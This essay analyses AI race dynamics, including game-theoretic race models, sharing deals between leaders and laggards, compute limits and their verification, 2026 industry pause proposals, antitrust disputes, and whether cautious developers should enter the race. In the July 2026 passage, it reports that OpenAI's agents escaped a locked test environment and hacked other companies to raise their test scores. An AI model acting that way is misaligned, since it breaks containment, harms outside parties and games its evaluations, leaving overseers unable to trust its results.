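Developers can tell one another how strong their systems are even if they keep their methods secret. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues traced that result partly to the assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. The published version of their work, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), shows how the effect of this knowledge changes as luck plays a larger part.

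They keep Armstrong's measure of performance, which is capability minus safety, but the better of two states no longer wins for certain. If its performance is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are level or far apart. If they are level, a state that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about *m*/4 percentage points, which is 0.25 points when *m* is 1, 1.5 when *m* is 6 and about 12 when *m* is 50. Both states are then tempted to lower their safety. If one state is a full unit ahead and *m* is 6, the same cut gains only about a hundredth as much as it would if they were level, so neither state has much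 reason to make it.

When capabilities are secret, the states cannot discover either fact, and a weak state gambles because it suspects it is behind. As *m* falls, evenly matched states quickly lose their reason to cut corners, so public knowledge becomes safer. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. This threshold depends on the assumed enmity and spread of capabilities.

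Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and had greatly increased spending and secrecy. This fits their model, but the war would also explain the change. On their account, developers should be open about their capabilities early in a race and more careful near the end.

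The 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues adds that, in AI, luck matters a great deal when researchers do not know which algorithms will work, but the current leader's advantage is more decisive when they can reach advanced AI by applying known algorithms with more compute. Publishing methods may therefore make it more dangerous to publish test scores, because once everyone knows the methods, resources and corner-cutting decide more of the outcome.

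Like Armstrong's, this model does not let competitors react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms that can react, and found that secrecy makes it harder for them to pace themselves together. If a firm can hide its progress for *L* years, it can go at top speed for that long before its competitor notices. In that time, it gains (1 − *g*)*L* years of top-speed progress on its competitor, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed.

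Suppose the two firms in the earlier invented example, where *g* was one half, also discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. If the risk of disaster from racing is 15 per cent a year, they can sustain pacing if new models stay hidden for no more than about three years. At 12 per cent the limit is 13 months, and at 11 per cent it is six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the time models stay hidden by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their unreleased models. This helps only while competitors still have time to respond, and they may not have time near the end of a race.

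### Sharing to keep a competitor out

A wide gap between competitors can be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on when states deploy technologies before learning how to reduce their risks, finds that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A leader that hoards its discoveries might therefore make a very hostile rival more likely to use risky technology.

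Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leader could instead use its discoveries to persuade a laggard not to race. They model two states that can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Eventually, one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.

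Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

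Whether the deal works depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth and how far behind the laggard is. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the deal, or drop out even without it. If they are worth more, the laggard would keep racing without a deal however far behind it was, and the deal may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to win, while at three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather stop sharing. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no deal works, whatever the gap.

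Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as bad in this example, there was no gap at which both sides would cooperate. The leader had less to fear from losing, so it was no longer willing to share.

Paying the laggard in money sometimes works too, but it can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader then stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race while it still has a chance, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier, so the deal can collapse before it starts. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

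The deal doesn't always require good monitoring. Cooperation was still possible for some parameter values in a version of the model where the laggard could research in secret, and in another where the leader could hide its discoveries. Secret research is less tempting when transformative AI is a long way off and accidents would do a lot of harm.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final 1968 text also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some of these countries were close to being able to build a bomb, which gave them bargaining power.

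The evidence on whether this exchange worked is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Security guarantees from the great powers mattered too. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was originally a trade of technology for restraint.

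A similar bargain over AI would be harder to make. A country can run a reactor without building a bomb, but the methods that produce a better commercial AI system also bring a developer closer to AGI. The model has only two competitors, while the AI race has several, so a leader that made a deal with one laggard might still have to race the others. The laggard would also have to accept that the leader will get transformative AI first, which would be hard for a hostile state. And a leader can trade only what it has not already published. Publishing research gives it to every competitor without requiring restraint in return, and nobody can withdraw it if a competitor starts racing.

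### What is worth withholding

Developers gain almost no safety by withholding the foundations of the field, which are already public. Withholding recent training methods can still make a developer that is behind spend more money, and probably delay it by some months. The case for withholding these methods becomes stronger as AI approaches the level at which extra time for safety work would matter most. But secrecy achieves less while the developer keeps selling models that competitors can distil.

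Releasing model weights calls for more caution, because a developer cannot take them back. Releasing a model that competitors have already matched changes the race very little, but releasing a frontier model immediately gives frontier capabilities to everyone with enough chips to run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible tiered policy, in which governments encourage open weights up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights spread power beyond a few companies, but that such benefits do not settle whether to release a particular model.

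The case for sharing research is clearest for safety methods. Bostrom considered openness about them "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. A competitor that can copy a safety method has less to gain from going without one, and a disaster at a developer that lacks the method could still harm a leader that keeps it secret.

Developers should usually disclose capability levels while competitors and governments still have time to respond. Near the end of a close race, it may be safer to tell an evaluator or a government than to tell every competitor. Bostrom pointed out that such disclosure would make it easier for a government to take over the leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

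There is a good case for being open about plans and goals at every stage, because competitors who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to rush. In Armstrong's model, this corresponds to lower enmity, which leads every team to make safer choices. But a published promise is easy to break, so Bostrom also suggested giving competitors a stake in one another's success, for example by having them own each other's shares.

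A developer shares the least when it doesn't release a new model. But this gives competitors reason to suspect a secret lead, which makes it harder for them to agree to slow down. The developer can reduce that suspicion by letting an outside evaluator report how capable the model is, while keeping the weights and training methods private.

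## Can competitors stop together when the methods are known?

Nobody can withdraw methods that researchers have already published. But developers also need chips, electricity and skilled staff, and a shortage of any one of these is enough to stop a project. An agreement to slow or halt AI development could therefore control chips and leave the papers online. How long it would work depends largely on whether people keep finding ways to train models with less compute.

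### Why chips are the usual target

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. China makes its own AI chips without ASML's best machines. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Chhabra was arguing for export controls, but the same bottleneck would help enforce an agreement that China had joined.

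Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, takes many months to build, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Outside researchers have estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

### What inspectors could find

A rough calculation shows how small a hidden site could be. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. One chip would then do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run at the limit would take about 290,000 chip-days. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

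| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.14 megawatts |

A site with 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse, and its electricity use would not stand out. But a competitor that cheated would have to keep the site secret for more than nine months. Staff would come and go in that time, and any of them could report it. Inspectors could find hidden sites one at a time, as long as they found each one before it finished its training run.

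Counting chips is fairly easy if it starts at the factory. Manufacturers could register each new chip, owners could report where it was, and inspectors could check those reports. However, companies have already sold millions of chips without a register, and smugglers have taken some to China despite export controls. The number of these unregistered chips in use would fall as they wore out.

It is harder to tell what a known chip is doing. A data centre can train a new model on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so inspectors could limit it by restricting the connections between groups of chips. They could also rerun samples of the recorded work to check that the owner had described it honestly. But when a model learns by trial and error, it spends much of its time generating answers, which looks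 much like serving customers. A developer could also spread one run over several sites, as some groups have already done with smaller models. No company or government would want foreign inspectors to see its weights, so the inspectors would need to check the work without learning its secrets.

### How research wears down a limit

Even if inspectors caught every violation, a fixed limit on compute would eventually fail. Let *C* be the permitted compute, and suppose that a dangerous system would need *R* times as much today. If better methods divide the requirement by *g* every year, then after *t* years the system needs *RC*/*g*ᵗ. The limit stops protecting anyone when this has fallen to *C*, which happens when *g*ᵗ = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

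*t* = log *R* / log *g*.

If a dangerous system needs 100 times the permitted compute and efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit holds for about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). With a 1.5-fold improvement a year, it holds for about 11.4 years.

| Compute a dangerous system needs today | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
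| 100 times the limit | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

When efficiency improves threefold a year, making a compute limit ten times stricter extends it by only 2.1 years. A limit that would last 4.2 years at that rate would last more than seven years longer if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year. This is the main reason to restrict research as well as compute.

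These numbers depend on guesses. Nobody knows *R*, because nobody has built the dangerous system. A single discovery could also use up several years at once. A limit would change *g* too. Developers find better methods by running experiments, so a limit that covered experiments would slow their progress. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and existing models could continue to do it without a forbidden training run.

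Governments could also lower the limit every year, as Yudkowsky proposed. If they halved it annually while efficiency tripled, the gap would shrink by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the agreement would again last 11.4 years. But after ten years the limit would be about a thousandth of its original level. The smallest forbidden run, which once took 10,000 chips for a month, would then take about ten chips for a month, and inspectors would have to watch university departments and small businesses. Efficiency gains also help cheats. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the hidden site with 1,000 chips could train a model in about one month that would originally have taken nine and a half months.

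Continued research also makes it dangerous to end the agreement. If efficiency tripled every year during a four-year limit, the same chips would be 81 times as effective by the end, and whoever broke the agreement first could make a very large jump in capability.

### Should a treaty restrict research?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can build it without risking catastrophe. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, but people could still use today's safe applications. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust one another.

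Like efficiency research, research on training one model across many small sites could defeat such an agreement. A better method would make cheating easier to hide, even if it made no model more capable.

The objection from scientific freedom is serious. A method that halves the compute needed to train a dangerous system would probably do the same for a model that reads medical scans. Most of this research is ordinary mathematics and computer science, and researchers often can't tell in advance which results will matter. Officials would have to judge unpublished ideas, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. In the United States, such a ban would also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the American government won a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped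 the case months later after a newspaper printed similar material.

Still, democracies already restrict some science. Weapons designers are not allowed to publish what they know, and laboratories need permission to work with certain pathogens. A treaty could also limit the compute that companies use for experiments instead of policing papers. Since the leading developers use most of their compute for experiments, this would slow a large part of the research, though it would do little about ideas that need only a few chips to test.

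Critics are right that a research ban could not be fully enforced, but it could still be useful. If it reduced the annual gain from threefold to twofold, the limit in the example would last 6.6 years instead of 4.2. Uneven enforcement is the greater danger, because if academics obeyed the ban and one government's secret laboratory did not, that government would gain an advantage over everyone who complied.

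### What developers proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, provided that several leading developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). This position fits an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do too. Days later OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

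The subject became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their test scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

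A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

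In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reprints the letter and a count of its signatures. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought that the letter understated the danger and that security measures would be useless against machines that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagree about the size of the risk could all sign. The vagueness made the letter popular but left open when to slow down, by how much and who decides.

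#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately, through the company's own promise.

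Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. A simple compute limit could give developers that much time in most of the cases in the table above. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly treats restraint as one of three things that make development safer, along with progress on safety and better evaluation of risks.

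The November essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier and lists what Anthropic is already doing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) give the details.

| Measure | Anthropic's own practice | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Has begun | Every frontier company |
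| Wait before a new model helps to build a stronger one | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Holding back training | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | Government or licensed testers could block training |
| Holding back release | No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Testers could block release |

The law would also require a risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model began, and would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company can therefore drop them, but would have to do so publicly.

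The waiting period would slow AI-driven research without stopping it, because a company could keep using its previous model. But it could still erode the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each wait delayed the next model by a full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. This may be why Amodei combines the proposal with tighter export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills on the subject.

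Amodei refuses to endorse a halt, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He says that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones, or that would protect companies that comply with it from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful management can make the risks very small. A reader who doubts this has reason to prefer something closer to MIRI's draft.

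### How governments have replied

The letter's main request was to the American government, whose response has been mixed. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Amodei's September plan within hours, Parekh writes, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it and Washington called it a hoax. But according to Amodei, a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit which AI systems anyone may train.

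China's position on a joint slowdown is much less clear. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. These steps show that it is willing to discuss the subject, but neither was an offer to limit training. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before its June call for a pause. One university centre does not speak for Beijing, but its comment shows how easily people in China could take a proposal from the leading company as an attempt to protect its lead.

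Any agreement between the United States and China would have to deal with their unequal supplies of compute. If each side kept the chips it had, China would accept a lasting disadvantage. If both had to keep training runs below the same size, the United States would give up much of the benefit of its larger data centres. Under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate while the United States kept restricting China's access to chips. China would have little reason to agree to this unless it was itself afraid of uncontrolled AI.

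### The antitrust dispute

American companies face a legal obstacle even among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between them to improve products more slowly looks like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in his September essay that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

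On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It includes no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Statements from several executives that they favour a slower pace are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan would be, but the case shows why company lawyers might be nervous about even discussing such a plan.

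Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, not the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

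Critics of the industry share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf asks why an industry should police itself when its leading company expects to tell investors about a $30 trillion market.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. The Department of Justice, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that existing law may not let a court weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures.

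This obstacle applies mainly to private agreements. If a law required every frontier company to wait 90 days, the companies could comply without making an agreement among themselves. Another expert in the Chamber's survey recommended this kind of advance regulation. Such a law would also answer Karpf's objection, since elected officials would set the pace instead of the companies that profit from it.

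### Trust and technical limits

If inspectors could see every chip and know what it was doing, the fear of secret cheating would largely disappear, removing one of the strongest reasons for each side to keep racing. But better monitoring would not settle the political disagreements. The United States and China would still have to agree on whose advantage to freeze, and developers who think the danger is small would still see no reason to stop.

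If the American and Chinese governments trusted each other completely, they could stop the largest projects at once, because they control or can influence nearly everyone able to pay for a frontier training run. But each year of published research would let smaller companies and poorer countries build what only the leaders could build before, and trust between the two governments would not stop them. An agreement that started with two governments and a handful of companies would have to add parties every year, unless it also slowed the research.

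## Should a cautious team try to build it first?

A cautious developer that expects others to build AGI regardless still has to work out whether joining the race would lower the risk. It may lose, and competitors respond to its entry. The simplest calculation assumes instead that it is sure to win and that its competitors carry on as before.

### The entry condition

Let *R* be the probability of catastrophe if the cautious team stays out. If the team enters, it wins with probability *w*, and its system then causes a catastrophe with probability *c*. Otherwise a competitor wins, with a risk of *r*. Entry lowers the risk only if

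*wc* + (1 − *w*)*r* < *R*.

Suppose *R* is 30 per cent, the cautious team's own risk is 15 per cent and its chance of winning is 0.4. If its entry doesn't change how competitors behave, the total risk is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30, or 24 per cent, so entry helps. But suppose its entry makes everyone hurry, raising its own risk to 20 per cent and the others' to 40. The total is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40, or 32 per cent, so entry does harm, even though the cautious team's risk is still half that of its competitors and it is just as likely to win.

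In this example, the tighter race raises both risks by a third. If it had raised them by a quarter, entry would have left the overall risk unchanged, because 24 × 1.25 is 30. In general, if the cautious team's risk is a fraction *f* of its competitors' and the tighter race multiplies every risk by *m*, entry helps only if *m* is less than 1/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)). The table shows how far entry can raise everyone's risk before it does more harm than good.

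| Cautious team's risk compared with its competitors' | 10% chance of winning | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 5% | 25% | 54% |
| Nine-tenths as large | 1% | 4% | 8% |

A team that is only slightly safer than its competitors can therefore justify entering only if it barely affects the race. The same is true of a team with little chance of winning, although a weak team may also worry its competitors less.

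The condition covers only the first AGI but, as Yudkowsky objected, finishing first may not settle the outcome. If a careless competitor finished soon afterwards with a system that still carried a 30 per cent risk, and that risk was independent of the cautious team's 15 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.7, or 40.5 per cent.

### How competitors respond

The effect of entry on *r* is the hardest quantity to estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that gain by arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the increases are more informative than the levels. The increases come entirely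 from the developers' choices, because Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given speed fixed. Each developer puts 11 per cent of its compute into making models more capable when there are two developers, and 50 per cent when there are three.

These figures give a rough idea of how safe a third developer would have to be for its entry to reduce the overall risk. If it had a one-in-three chance of winning and raised its competitors' risk from 53 to 75 per cent, its own risk would have to be below about 9 per cent. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, while in Gan's model any developer's system can. Gan's model also treats developers as identical, and a third one that moved slowly would presumably provoke the others less.

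Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can make things better in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, their model implies that when one developer convincingly commits to going slowly, competitors should slow down too, and that a government project designed for safety could have this effect. Making a convincing commitment is easier for a publicly funded project than for a start-up that must show investors fast progress. In Gan's model, competitors slow down in response to a little restraint by one developer if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up.

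*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Even a team that means to be careful can have this effect, because competitors can see its hiring and its chips but have to guess at its intentions.

### Spending a lead on safety

A cautious winner is supposed to be safer because it can pause while it is ahead to test and repair its system. Early in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, there would be "no options". He favoured export controls on chips partly because they could widen the gap without American developers having to go faster, though he conceded that the plan might be futile.

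Amodei later estimated that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A lead over China also does not give one American company a lead over another. In the interview, Amodei pointed out that a law can bind all the American companies at once. That would let them use a national lead to work on safety, but the benefit would come from the law rather than from the cautious company finishing first.

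In Gan's illustrative model, a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period, with safety research continuing, cuts the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. A six-month pause cuts it to about 57 per cent, and a three-month pause to about 66 per cent. A lead as long as developers now have would therefore allow a modest reduction in risk, if safety research is as productive as the model assumes.

Pausing for safety research also uses up a team's lead. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the leader runs ahead of safety research to a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety research or its competitor catches up. The follower goes at top speed throughout. In this model, even a leader that cares only about profit sometimes pauses, so caution isn't the only possible reason to do it. But if the competitor catches up first, the leader loses its lead while safety research is still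 behind.

The team must also be willing to stop if its models become too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do. This condition may be sensible, since a lone pause could achieve little, but it removes much of the reason for wanting a cautious team in the lead, because in a close race that team would keep going just as the others do.

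There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic held back the release of its first Claude model, and in 2026 it delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. It gave something up both times, but neither decision paused development for close to the six months in Amodei's example. Holding back a release doesn't stop a company from training its next model.

### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

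Founders have tried the cautious team's plan several times. Demis Hassabis and two partners made the first attempt when they founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers in a single team, according to *Book review*, a forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. The plan could work only if the other leading researchers joined him or stayed out of the race. It also needed money, and in 2014 DeepMind turned down an offer from Musk and sold itself to Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute.

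The sale gave other people a reason to distrust DeepMind. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's founders presented their laboratory as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI. Altman's 2015 email had proposed that someone other than Google build it first. Musk also distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that Page had called him a speciesist for putting human survival first, a view Musk found "insane".

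Consulting critics may not reassure them. Mallaby also reports that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, where they heard its plans, and that both then backed OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

OpenAI soon split as well. Musk left in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him more control. Altman testified that Musk no longer believed the company could be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Seven former OpenAI leaders started Anthropic in 2021 (Fortune, 2026), and accounts of the split usually cite disagreements about safety and OpenAI's direction. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which said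 it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

Each of these companies became an additional developer instead of replacing the one its founders distrusted, because DeepMind and OpenAI both continued. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, but they did not merge.

#### What entry brought with it

The teams that entered the race needed far more money than their founders had planned for. Musk and Altman disagreed about almost everything at their 2026 trial, but O'Brien writes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) that both thought building AI would take enormous sums. Altman defended OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise that money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and OpenAI,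 Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to sell shares to the public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

This matters to the entry condition because *c* is the risk from the team when it finishes, not when it started. Founders have tried to protect their original aims with special structures. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists several that failed, including an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work and OpenAI's nonprofit board. A team that must keep raising billions will find it harder to stop than it expected.

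Recruitment has a similar hidden drawback. A careful entrant attracts new people to the field, but it also hires careful people away from its competitors. If the people it hires from an older laboratory were the ones arguing for caution there, *r* rises even if the race goes no faster.

On the other hand, a developer at the frontier can influence what others do. Amodei told ChinaTalk that when one company voluntarily sets an example, the threat of legislation makes the others behave better, because regulators have more reason to pursue companies that look irresponsible by comparison. This account fits the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Meta and xAI now have them too. But the Future of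 Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also noted that companies had been updating them as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the example set by other companies was not the only influence.

Safety research that spreads from a careful entrant to its competitors should help as well, though competitors may respond by going faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

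#### The release of ChatGPT

The clearest case of an entrant speeding up the race is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, AI companies had generally been cautious about releasing new models to the public. *Book review* says that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had one but was holding it back. If Mallaby's account is right, a careful company hurried a competitor just by having a model it might release.

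Consumers took up ChatGPT so quickly that, in Mallaby's words, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google merged its two main AI groups that spring and put its effort into the Gemini models. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes how those models later sent OpenAI into a "code red" of its own.

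There is no equally clear case of an established developer slowing down because a careful one had entered the field. The closest came in autumn 2026, when the heads of several competitors backed Amodei's call to pace development. It is too early to tell whether they will slow down as a result.

#### The missing comparison

This history can't show that the world would be safer if the later entrants had stayed out. Deep learning was improving rapidly throughout the period, which attracted founders and made models more capable. The race might have sped up at about the same time without the later entrants. Google already had an unreleased chatbot, so ChatGPT probably brought forward the public contest by more than it brought forward the technology.

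OpenAI's effect on the technology is harder to dismiss. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated the value of simply making models larger and fell behind for a time, so OpenAI did something DeepMind would not have done that year. But some other company might have tried making models larger soon afterwards. If nobody had, a single corporation might now control the most advanced AI, with no competitor able to check its safety claims.

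Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, partly because the book traces the split to quarrels between Musk, Altman and Hassabis that had nothing to do with China. The quarrels show that the race could have begun at a different time and in a different way, but not that it could have been avoided for long, since other ambitious people could read the same papers and could have quarrelled too.

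Nobody can observe *R* either. There has been no catastrophe, so the record doesn't show how much entrants changed the probability of disaster. It does show how they affected speed and spending, and the evidence on speed counts against the hope that careful entrants slow a race.

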